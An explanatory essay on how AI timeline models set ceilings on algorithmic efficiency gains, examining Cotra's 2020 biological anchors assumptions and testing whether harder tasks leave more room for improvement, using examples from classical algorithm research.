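# Does algorithmic progress depend on how hard the task is? Setting efficiency ceilings in AI timeline models

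## What is a ceiling on algorithmic efficiency, and what counts as a harder task?

An AI timeline model gives a date, or a spread of dates, for when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level. Some of these models treat computation as the scarce input. The modeller guesses how much computation it would take to train a very capable system with today's methods, then estimates when somebody could afford it. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

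Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result over the years, but they cannot do so forever. The *efficiency ceiling* is the largest total factor by which they could ever reduce it, counted from a stated year. Every long-range AI timeline model needs a value for this ceiling, and Cotra chose higher values for the hypotheses that require the most training computation. That choice makes sense if harder tasks allow more algorithmic progress, but "harder" has at least four meanings here, and "more algorithmic progress" has three.

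### Counting computation

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total work in a training run, unlike FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude (OOM), each a factor of ten, so 3 OOM is a factor of 1,000. One OOM is about 3.3 halvings.

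A *compute requirement* is the FLOP needed to train a system to a given capability with the best methods of a given year. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lowers this requirement. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. Some authors instead use the term "software progress", which explicitly includes better training data.

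If an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach some score and a new one needs 100, the *compute-equivalent gain* is 10×. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure this gain. The first step is to train a model with compute C using the old method, then apply the new method with the same C, and record the performance each time. The second is to estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the new method's performance. The gain is C′/C, which is 1,000/100 in this example.

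An efficiency gain can change with the size of the run. Suppose a new method has a 10× gain in small runs. If the old method needs 10,000 units of compute to match what the new one does with 1,000, the gain is still 10×. If it needs 50,000, the gain has grown to 50× and is *scale-dependent*. Gains can also change with the task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on following instructions, had a gain above 3,900× at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. So both gains and ceilings have to be specified for a particular pair of methods and a particular task.

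The standard example comes from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks the least compute needed to train a network to the accuracy that AlexNet, a well-known neural network, reached in 2012. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half the FLOP.

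*Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. With the new method from the example above, a laboratory with 500 units of physical compute has 5,000 units of effective compute by the old method's standard. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the physical compute in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by a 25-fold algorithmic gain over the same years to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of their paper speculative, since the 25-fold figure came from a single image task.

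### The forecast, and why the requirement stops falling

The model can be drawn as two lines. One is the compute requirement for transformative AI, which starts at the level needed with the starting year's methods and falls as algorithms improve. The other is the largest amount of training compute that anyone can pay for. In Cotra's version, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, this line rises because compute gets cheaper and developers become willing to spend more. The forecast date is the year in which the lines meet. They can start very far apart. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of Cotra's report, put the cost of training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks at around a million trillion dollars at the time of writing, well beyond total world wealth.

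*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) keeps the compute requirement fixed in terms of 2020 methods and treats algorithmic progress as growth in effective compute. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. This gives the same date as lowering the requirement over time, provided that the modeller counts each algorithmic gain only once.

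Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold improvement works out to one halving of the required compute every 16 months. If that continued for a century, there would be 75 halvings, or about 22.6 OOM, and GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP would shrink to fewer than three operations. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimate for language models, roughly one halving every eight months, the same reduction would take about fifty years. No procedure can learn a language from three operations, because it has to take in some data and process it. So there is a smallest sufficient amount of computation, even if nobody knows what it is.

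Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, guesses that software could raise effective compute by about 12 OOM before reaching those limits. It adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before then. The ceiling in the timeline model is therefore a limit that progress may never reach. If progress does reach it, only cheaper chips and larger budgets can bring the date closer.

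### Rate, room and effort

When somebody claims that a task will see "more algorithmic progress", the claim can be about any of three quantities.

The *rate* is how fast the requirement falls, usually stated as a *halving time*. Published rates differ a good deal. The estimated halving time is 16 months for image recognition and eight months for language models. For recent systems, an essay by Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10× a year when all of training is counted, which is a halving about every three and a half months. Its 80% interval runs from 2× to 50× a year.

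The *room for improvement* is the efficiency ceiling expressed in orders of magnitude, or how far the requirement can fall in total. A measured rate of progress is little help in estimating it. If the ceiling for AlexNet-level accuracy, counted from 2012, were 1,000×, the 44× achieved by 2019 would leave a further factor of 23. If the ceiling were 50×, almost no improvement would remain. The seven-year record is consistent with either ceiling. Hernandez and Brown also report that OpenAI cut the compute needed to train its Dota 2 player fivefold in two months, a halving every 25 days. They warn that this rate reflects one group's work over a short period and belongs to a different regime from the image results. It isn't a sound basis for extrapolating even one year, which would imply a factor of about 25,000.

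*Effort per halving* is the research it takes to cut the requirement in half once more. Economists' models of research usually express this through a "returns" parameter, r, where each doubling of the total research ever done on a problem multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r = 1 and a field has put in 100 researcher-years so far, the next halving takes another 100 researcher-years, the one after that 200, and the one after that 400. With a steady 100 researchers, those halvings take one, two and four years. If the field instead starts with 100 researchers and doubles in size every year, each halving takes one year, even though the task and the room for improvement are the same. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) accordingly uses separate parameters for the returns to research and the distance to the limits.

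A task can therefore have a lot of room for improvement and still progress slowly. Suppose task A has 6 OOM of room and a halving time of five years, while task B has 1 OOM of room and a halving time of one year. B's requirement falls tenfold in a little over three years and then stops falling, while A's has fallen only fourfold by year ten. A passes B in about the seventeenth year and keeps improving until about the hundredth. Forecasts for 2035 and 2100 would therefore rank the two tasks in opposite orders.

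Stagnation is just as hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms, in which many did not improve while others improved massively. A family can stagnate because the best algorithm is already in use, or because a much better one exists but nobody has found it or cared to look. The record of improvement alone is not enough to tell which.

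### What "harder" can mean

In timeline models, a harder task is one that takes **more compute to learn with present methods**. Davidson measures how much harder a task is by how much more effective compute training would take. Karnofsky explains that a bigger model needs more operations for each attempt at a task, and that a million attempts at an hour-long task take more compute than a million attempts at a one-second task. But the amount also depends on how people set up the training, so an estimate of difficulty can go out of date. Writing an essay looks like a long task, for example, but a model that has learned to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay can write a whole one by repeating that step.

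One kind of harder task is a higher level on a capability scale, where the task stays the same and the required score goes up. AlexNet scored 79.1% on a standard image test that counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 92.9%. The higher level is clearly harder to reach, but the scale doesn't measure how much harder. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of about five points.

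A harder task can be **a larger instance of the same problem**. Classical computer science mostly measures difficulty this way. When sorting a list of n items, for example, the number of steps grows as n² with a simple method and, on average, as n log n with quicksort. Ignoring constant factors, quicksort takes about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. Here n is an exact measure of difficulty. Hernandez and Brown consider the same analysis impractical for deep learning, because neural networks produce approximate answers and there is no comparably clear measure of how difficult their problems are.

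A task can also be harder because it has no clear benchmark or because it combines several problems. Cotra herself raised this sense of difficulty in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints. Large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a well-defined score. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so researchers can only use proxies to reduce the compute needed to train one. Such a model may also need progress on vision, language and motor control more or less separately. Suppose each accounts for 100 units of a 300-unit compute requirement. A tenfold improvement in vision alone reduces the total to 210, an overall gain of about 1.4×. This kind of difficulty is a reason to expect slower progress, but it does not by itself reduce the total room for improvement, since the other two parts may be just as improvable once researchers work on them.

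Evidence about one of these senses may not carry over to another. The sorting result follows from counting steps, and it doesn't show that a vaguer task, or one with a higher pass mark, also has more room for improvement. Hernandez and Brown were surprised to find nearly the same halving time, 16 months and 17, at two accuracy levels on one image test. They still left open whether the techniques behind those gains would help much with certain reasoning tasks, which had not received the same investment or shown the same progress.

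### Catching up and going first

Most measurements of algorithmic progress start from a capability that somebody has already reached and track how much less compute others need to repeat it. This is *catch-up progress*, and the 44× figure for AlexNet is an example. Transformative AI does not exist yet, so a timeline model needs to estimate progress at the frontier, which is how much algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time.

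Catch-up progress can be faster or slower than progress at the frontier. It can be faster because later developers have help that the pioneer lacked, such as *distillation*, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's essay describes one case, DistilBERT, that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. Whoever trains the world's most capable model has no more capable model to distill. But catch-up figures also leave out efficiency gains made before a capability first appeared. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, until it matched AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more. A catch-up series would miss that gain because it begins with AlphaGo. For this reason, they suspect that efficiency often improves faster before a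 capability arrives than after. Their argument is plausible, but it relies on an estimate for a training run that nobody carried out.

Astral Codex Ten blurs these distinctions in explaining why Cotra's forecast date was too late. It attributes faster progress at the frontier of AI to the frontier being a hard task with lots of room left, whereas AlexNet was an easy task where the easiest gains had already been made. This infers the rate of progress from the room left for improvement, and compares catching up to an old capability with reaching new ones for the first time. The explanation may be right about the rate, but faster progress at the frontier would be compatible with either a high or a low ceiling.

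## What did the 2020 biological anchors report assume about harder problems?

Cotra wrote the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within ten to twenty years. She estimated how much computation it would take to train one transformative model with 2020 methods. A transformative model here is a single system that would transform the economy if people ran copies of it everywhere. Nobody could measure the computation required, so she made six estimates and gave each a probability. She then gave each estimate its own halving time and ceiling.

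### Six estimates of one number

Cotra started from the human brain, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated to perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times that. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, she explained that human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. An eye, for example, has more megapixels than a camera and takes less energy to make. She estimated this gap at a couple of orders of magnitude, then subtracted one because a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person.

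For three of the six hypotheses, she put this figure into a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation per *subjective second*, the amount of work a person would do in a second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. KP^α is the number of data points needed to set them, with K and α estimated from how existing networks scale. H is the *effective horizon length*, or how long the model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns the video game StarCraft only from wins and losses gets one data point per ten-minute game, so its H is 600 seconds. All else equal, training it takes 600 times as much computation as it would if H were one second.

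Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. That range alone spreads the three estimates over seven orders of magnitude. The six hypotheses, from cheapest to most expensive, are:

- Lifetime: training takes an amount of computation based on what a human brain performs while growing up.
- Short horizon: training a roughly brain-sized network works with feedback after seconds or minutes.
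- Genome: the model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- Medium horizon: the brain-sized network needs feedback over intermediate spans.
- Long horizon: the network needs feedback over very long spans, such as a few subjective years.
- Evolution: training has to repeat the search that produced the human brain, so the estimate adds up the neural computation of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons.

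Cotra's assumptions about algorithmic progress were as follows. The requirements are medians, since each hypothesis is itself a wide probability distribution.

| Hypothesis | Requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Room for improvement | Requirement in 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 OOM | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10^30 |
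| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 OOM | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 OOM | 10^36 |

The Short horizon row is slightly inconsistent. The stated room is 2 OOM, but a fall from 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 is a factor of about 33, or 1.5 OOM. Slow progress can't explain the gap, because Lifetime has the same room and a longer halving time and still reaches its full 2 OOM by 2100. The gap may be due to rounding. But if 1.5 is the right figure, Short horizon has less room than Lifetime, which requires less compute, and the pattern of more room for hypotheses that require more compute doesn't hold between the first two hypotheses.

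The Lifetime figure is also higher than its description suggests. Thirty years at 10^15 FLOP per second adds up to about 10^24 FLOP, ten times what GPT-3 took. The median in the table is 10,000 times that total. Cotra told Filan that she had reduced the probability of any value at which a transformative model would already be cheap to train, because somebody would probably have trained one. This probably accounts for part of the difference.

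If the halving times stayed constant, the requirements would reach their ceilings after 20 to 33 years, between about 2040 and 2053. Cotra instead used a logistic curve, so the requirements fall at a steady rate at first and then more and more slowly. Her ceilings therefore take full effect only after about 2060. Since her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, she considered the forecast more sensitive to the rate of progress than to the ceiling.

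### Why the cheaper hypotheses got less room

Filan asked Cotra how much the current state of algorithms had influenced her estimates. In her answer, Cotra explained that she set unequal ceilings because she assumed that the paths that need very little compute now are "closer to the best they can be", so she gave them less room to improve.

This is a reasonable guess, but she had no measurements to support it. When Filan asked how she had chosen where progress would level off, she said that she had basically made the numbers up, "with very little to go on, basically nothing to go on". For the hardware ceiling, she had at least a rule of thumb. Computing hardware had improved by about 12 OOM in 75 years and seemed to be slowing, so she assumed half as much, 6 OOM, over the next 80 years. She had no comparable record for the algorithms that train a general-purpose model.

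In a passage of the report that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main inputs: the 2020 requirements, the price of computation and spending. When she introduced the report in her post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" because she had concentrated on the structure of the framework. The ceilings are therefore best treated as provisional, and later modellers don't need strong evidence to change them.

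Her reason also explains the room for improvement better than it explains the halving times. Progress on a logistic curve slows near the ceiling, so a path with little room left should also improve more slowly, but the halving times in the table match the room only loosely. Genome and Medium horizon both have 3 OOM of room, and their requirements differ only by a factor of ten, yet their halving times are three years and two years.

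Even the claim that the largest compute requirement falls fastest is open to dispute. Rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating an environment as well as the animals in it, and better learning algorithms would not necessarily reduce the compute needed for the environment. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter found it plausible that the Evolution requirement would fall more slowly than the neural-network ones, but thought that it could also fall faster. The discussion also includes a guess that optimising the simulation could reduce the requirement by 6 orders of magnitude, which is more than Cotra's whole allowance for the Evolution hypothesis, but there is little evidence for either guess.

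The horizon formula suggests a more specific argument for unequal room, though not the one Cotra gave Filan. The Long horizon requirement is ten million times the Short horizon one because of H. If researchers can give a model useful feedback sooner, for example by rewarding each step in the right direction, H shrinks and the requirement shrinks in proportion. Cotra discusses several strategies of this kind. If they worked perfectly, Long horizon would have up to 7 OOM more room than Short horizon, rather than the 2 OOM more she allowed. But they may well not work. Cotra also argues that a transformative model may need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, and quick proxy rewards might fail to teach those. The right amount of extra room therefore depends on how much of a long task a model can learn from short-term feedback.

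### Room counted from which year?

Cotra counted her ceilings from 2020, but her requirements are only loosely tied to that year. She acknowledged to Filan that someone could have made the basic argument from the brain at any time since about 1950 and might have reached the same central estimate. A forecaster who did so in 1960 would have projected future algorithmic gains from the same number as Cotra, even though sixty years of those gains had already occurred by the time she used it.

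She tried to deal with this in two ways. She compared present-day technologies with their natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes, because the comparison would have looked worse in 1960. She also made the distribution for model size so wide that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would make little difference.

The second remedy works for the requirement, which is already uncertain by many orders of magnitude, but it helps much less with the ceiling. The Lifetime hypothesis allows 2 OOM of progress in total. If its estimate described the methods of 2010, a halving time of 3.5 years would have used up about 0.9 OOM, nearly half of that total, by 2020. For Evolution, a two-year halving time would use up 1.5 of 5 OOM over ten years, which is a smaller share but still a large one.

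### How steeply the ceiling rises with cost

From the Lifetime hypothesis to the Evolution hypothesis, the training compute requirement rises by 13 orders of magnitude (OOM) and the ceiling on algorithmic progress rises by 3 OOM. The ceiling therefore rises by about 0.23 OOM for each additional OOM of required compute, so a requirement ten times higher comes with a ceiling about 1.7 times higher. A straight line fitted through all six hypotheses has nearly the same slope, 0.24.

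The six hypotheses are rival estimates for the same task, training a transformative model, so at most one of them can be close to the truth. They do not compare easy tasks with hard ones. Somebody who believes a higher estimate may also believe that there is more waste to cut, but that would not show that harder tasks leave more room for algorithmic improvement. Data on how algorithms improve across different tasks therefore bears on Cotra's ceilings only indirectly.

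The right slope for rival estimates depends on why their 2020 requirements differ. If the best possible algorithm needs the same amount of computation under every hypothesis, say the 10^26 FLOP that Lifetime reaches in 2100, then better methods could remove every extra OOM in the 2020 requirement, and the slope is 1. Long horizon would then have 12 OOM of room for improvement and Evolution 15. If a higher requirement instead means only that the task is inherently more demanding, the best possible algorithm needs more computation by the same factor, all six hypotheses have equal room, and the slope is 0.

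Cotra's slope is much closer to 0. The requirements in her table still span 10 OOM in 2100, so she treated about three-quarters of the original disagreement as permanent. She remarked that paths that need less compute are closer to their lowest possible requirement, but she did not say how much closer, so her remark is compatible with any slope above 0. If that minimum is the same for every path, the remark implies a slope of 1.

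A slope below 1 is easy to defend. If training with today's methods really takes evolution-scale computation, that would be a sign that general intelligence is hard to find by any method, and should raise anyone's estimate of what the best possible algorithm needs. But this argument only shows that the slope is below 1, so it is as consistent with 0.5 as with 0.23. With Lifetime kept at 2 OOM, a slope of 0.5 would give Evolution 8.5 OOM of room.

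### Slower progress than image recognition

Cotra also adjusted for difficulty in the opposite direction. She began with the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image recognition. They had also reported a longer record from mathematical optimisation, where the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. A 2013 study by Katja Grace covered algorithmic progress in six other domains. Cotra did not examine it in detail, partly because most of it was not about machine learning. She relied on the reading of Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, who thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

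All of this evidence came from narrow problems. Because a transformative model has no benchmark and may combine several problems, Cotra lengthened the halving times to between 24 and 42 months. Over ten years, a compute requirement falls about 180-fold at a 16-month halving time, 32-fold at 24 months and 7-fold at 42 months. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in her forecast to these slow rates. She had written that there was "massive room for judgment" in adjusting the halving times and that some readers would think it more reasonable to shorten them instead.

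Difficulty affects algorithmic progress in her model in two opposite ways. Researchers have no score they can work on directly for a transformative model, as they do for image recognition, and this slows progress under all six hypotheses. Some hypotheses also require more computation than others, and she assumes faster progress under those. With both effects combined, the Evolution requirement takes 1.5 times as long to halve as the one for image recognition, and the Lifetime requirement takes 2.6 times as long.

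The two adjustments don't contradict each other, since they rest on different meanings of "harder", but they are in tension under the Long horizon hypothesis. Training takes a lot of compute under that hypothesis because a model has to act for a long time before anybody knows whether it did well. Testing whether a new training method is an improvement takes a lot of compute for the same reason. Cotra gave this row the shortest halving time in the table, but a high ceiling with a long halving time might have been a more natural combination, since the slow feedback that leaves a lot of room for better algorithms could also make them slow to find.

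### Breakthroughs

The ceilings in the table cover only what Cotra called incremental progress, the steady gains from better network designs and learning algorithms. She separately handled breakthroughs, which she defined as discoveries that make training a transformative model broadly feasible when it had been practically impossible.

To represent this, she included a probability that none of the six hypotheses provides enough computation. She told Filan that it starts at 10% in 2020 and declines to 3% by 2100, with the difference shared among the six in proportion to their existing probabilities. The effect of this decline is small and comes late. When she kept the figure at 10%, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 dropped from about 80% to 70%. When she instead removed all incremental progress, it dropped to 60%, and the probability by 2036 dropped from about 20% to 12%.

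She left out another kind of breakthrough, a discovery that lets people switch from an approach that needs a lot of compute to one that needs less. For example, she told Filan, there might be a 5% chance in 2020 that people know how to make the Lifetime approach work, rising to 50% by 2080. She did not model this because she would have had to make up how the probabilities change over time, and because she did not think it was very important.

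Because of this omission, Cotra's 5 OOM ceiling for Evolution limits only gradual refinement within one general approach to training. Suppose that in 2020 training would take the 10^41 FLOP of the Evolution hypothesis, and that somebody later discovers how a child's brain learns and can train a model for 10^28 FLOP. The requirement would have fallen by 13 OOM, so the true ceiling must have been at least that high, but the table allows only 5. A modeller who copies her ceilings without adding some allowance for changes of approach will understate how far the requirement could fall, especially for the hypotheses that require the most compute.

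### The 2022 update

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from about 20% in her original model) and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons, which did not include new efficiency ceilings, were that she now had a lower bar for what would count as transformative, that she found short-horizon training more promising, and that AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

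The shift towards short-horizon training still changes the amount of algorithmic progress in the forecast. If the 2020 table stays as it is, moving probability from the Medium to the Short horizon hypothesis means assuming 1 OOM less room for algorithmic progress and a halving time of three years instead of two. The forecast date still moves earlier, because the starting requirement is 3.5 OOM lower, which far outweighs the lost room. By 2100 the Short horizon requirement is still 100 times lower than the Medium one. Under Cotra's ceilings, then, anyone who lowers their estimate of the compute a transformative model needs must also expect less from better algorithms. Someone who doubts that low-compute paths are close to their best would keep the lower starting point but allow more progress, and would get an earlier date than Cotra wherever the ceiling or the halving time is what delays her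 forecast.

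## Why would a harder problem leave more room for better algorithms?

Cotra assumed that paths needing little computation are already close to their maximum efficiency, but she did not explain why. At least four arguments could support her. Classical computing is a good place to test them because its problems are exactly defined and have long records. For some of these problems, mathematicians have proved a minimum amount of work that any method must do.

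### Better growth rates pay more on larger problems

Some discoveries change how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. Replacing the simple n² method of sorting with one that takes about n log n steps, where log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, brings a larger gain on a longer list:

| Items in the list | Steps at n² | Steps at n log n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
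| 1 thousand | 10^6 | 10^4 | 100× (2 OOM) |
| 1 million | 10^12 | 2 × 10^7 | 50,000× (4.7 OOM) |
| 1 billion | 10^18 | 3 × 10^10 | 33 million× (7.5 OOM) |

From the shortest list to the longest, the number of steps the simple method takes rises by 12 OOM and the gain rises by 5.5 OOM, so each extra OOM of steps adds about 0.46 OOM of gain. In general, replacing a method that takes n^a steps with one that takes n^b gives a gain of n^(a−b), which is (a−b)/a OOM for each OOM of steps the old method takes. The slope of 0.23 in Cotra's ceilings would correspond to a fairly modest change, from n² to about n^1.5.

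Much larger changes have happened, as in the maximum subarray problem, which has uses in genetics. The task is to find the unbroken stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The obvious method adds up every stretch. A list of n numbers has about n²/2 stretches, and each takes up to n additions, so the work grows as n³. A better method goes through the list once, in about n steps. At each number, it finds the largest sum of any stretch ending there, which is either that number alone or that number plus the largest sum ending one place earlier. For the list 3, −5, 4, 2, these sums are 3, −2, 4 and 6, so the answer is 6. For a list of a million numbers, the second method is faster by a factor of about a trillion, which the Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares with a 30,000-fold improvement in hardware over 30 years.

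*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces how quickly this happened. Ulf Grenander proposed the problem in 1977 with the n³ method. Within two years, researchers had found methods that took n² and n log n steps, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found one that takes n steps. The growth rate can't improve further, because any method has to read every number at least once. The ceiling for this problem was therefore a speedup of about n² over the 1977 method. It was higher for longer lists, as the argument predicts, and researchers reached it in five years.

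However, the argument covers only discoveries that change how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem. A method that halves the computation in every step saves a factor of two whether there are a thousand items or a billion. The argument also compares large and small instances of one problem, so it does not imply that a different problem has more room for improvement because it requires more computation. It would apply to AI to the extent that gains in neural network training also grow with compute, as some of those in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* do.

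### Costly procedures have more parts to improve

An expensive procedure often has many stages, and each is an opportunity for somebody to find a saving. But if the stages add up to the total cost, the ones that nobody improves soon dominate it. Suppose that a procedure has three equally expensive parts and researchers make two of them 100 times cheaper. The new cost, as a share of the old one, is

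1/3 × 1/100 + 1/3 × 1/100 + 1/3 = 0.34

so the total gain is only about 2.9×. Even if the first two parts became free, the gain could not exceed 3×. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

A procedure with more parts can even have less room for improvement. Suppose each part has a 90% chance of allowing a 100-fold improvement and a 10% chance of allowing none. A procedure with one part then has 1.8 OOM of room on average. A procedure with ten equal parts has a 65% chance of containing at least one part that nobody can improve, and one such part limits the total gain to about 9-fold. The ten-part procedure has about 1.2 OOM of room on average.

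The argument works better when the compute requirement is a product of several factors. Training compute, for example, is the number of passes through the data times the compute per pass. In the AlexNet record, 22 times fewer passes, each using half the compute, gave the full 44-fold gain. The room for improvement in each factor, counted in OOM, adds to the total, so a requirement that is high because it has more factors could have more room. But the Long horizon estimate has the same factors as the Short horizon one and is higher because its value for the horizon length is larger. In Cotra's example of a model that needs separate progress on vision, language and motor control, the requirements add instead of multiplying, so the part that improves most slowly limits the total gain.

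### A very high estimate may describe a wasteful process

The Evolution hypothesis is the clearest case. Natural selection tests a mutation by letting an animal live with it, and the result shows little beyond how many offspring survived. An engineer who could measure the effect of each change directly would need far fewer trials. If training takes 10^41 FLOP because it has to repeat this search, better algorithms may avoid much of that computation.

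But the waste comes from the process, and a task can seem to need an enormous amount of computation simply because the only known process for it is a bad one. Sherry and Thompson give the example of binary search trees, which arrange items so that a computer can find any of them with a short series of comparisons. The problem is to find the tree with the shortest average search. One hundred items can form about 10^57 different trees, so checking them all would take more computation than Cotra estimates for repeating evolution. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method whose work grows as n³, which is about a million steps for 100 items. The same year, Hu and Tucker published one that grows as n log n, or fewer than a thousand steps, ignoring constant factors.

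In a timeline model, evolution's wastefulness adds to the room for better algorithms only if an evolution-like search was the best method available. If researchers in 2020 already knew a way to train a transformative model with less compute than repeating evolution, then the estimate of 10^41 FLOP was too high for 2020, and correcting it doesn't count as future algorithmic progress. A modeller who lowers the starting estimate for this reason but also keeps a high ceiling because evolution was wasteful counts the same reduction twice.

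### Hard tasks may still have their easy gains left

People often work on the tractable problems first, so harder problems have often had less research. A field that has had little research should have more easy improvements left. With r = 1 in the economists' model of research, a field that has used ten researcher-years needs only ten more for its next halving. Astral Codex Ten uses the same idea to explain why frontier AI improved faster than image recognition.

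Past neglect of a task also affects how much room is left, because a timeline model counts the ceiling from its starting year. If two tasks each allowed 6 OOM in total, and researchers had already found 3 OOM on one and none on the other, the neglected task would have twice as much left.

However, hard tasks tend to give researchers weaker feedback. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when the measurements guide the research. For instance, researchers can easily score voice recognition in a fixed setting, but not across all the settings in which people want to use it. Cotra had the same worry about transformative models.

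Testing an idea on a compute-intensive task can also take a lot of compute. A laboratory with 10^24 FLOP for experiments can run 10,000 tests that take 10^20 FLOP each, but only ten that take 10^23. This would matter little if small tests reliably predicted the results of large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, which describes a University of Chicago team's literature review and small-scale experiments, reports that the largest algorithmic advances could not just be scaled up from smaller versions, and that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate them. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* suggests more generally that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore until hardware improves.

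Slow feedback makes the remaining gains harder to find without reducing the room for improvement, so "easy gains" may be the wrong name for them. Difficulty is also different from neglect, since some very hard problems have been researched heavily and many easy ones not at all.

### What happened to 113 families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson's survey is the broadest record of how classical algorithms improved. They reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, and grouped algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem. They included only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct or optimal answer. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case work grew more slowly with the size of the input. By this standard, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

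The results vary enormously. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. At the other end, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These were mostly problems whose first algorithm took exponential time, meaning that each extra item multiplies the work by some factor, until somebody found a method that takes polynomial time, such as n² or n³. For 110 of the families, Sherry and Thompson also compared the average yearly improvement with that of computer hardware:

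| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% a year |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% a year |

The median family outpaces hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion.

The table supports the growth-rate argument less strongly than it first appears to, because the rise from row to row follows from the method. Every row uses the same discoveries in the same years, evaluated at a different n, and Sherry and Thompson included only discoveries that changed a growth rate. The gain from a better growth rate always increases with n. For nearest-neighbour search, finding the stored item most similar to a given one, it rises from 15× for a hundred items to about 4 million× for 100 million. The survey does show how common these discoveries are. Making a problem larger increases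 the gain only where somebody has found a better growth rate, and even at a billion items most families still lag behind hardware and nearly half have hardly improved.

A more direct test is whether the families that started out hardest improved the most. In the survey, 31% of families began with an algorithm that takes exponential time or worse. This group includes the largest improvements, but even if all of the transformed 14% came from it, more than half of its families had no comparable breakthrough.

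Part of this apparent stagnation comes from how Sherry and Thompson count improvements. When one exponential algorithm replaces another, they record no effective improvement, because the problem remains too large to solve. If a new method reduces the work from 2^200 steps to 2^100, it saves a factor of about 10^30, but the remaining 10^30 steps are still more than anyone could carry out. Zero was a sensible score for a computer user in 2021. In a timeline model, the same change would be 30 OOM of progress towards a threshold that somebody may eventually reach. The survey's results therefore don't rule out a lot of unrecorded progress on the hardest problems.

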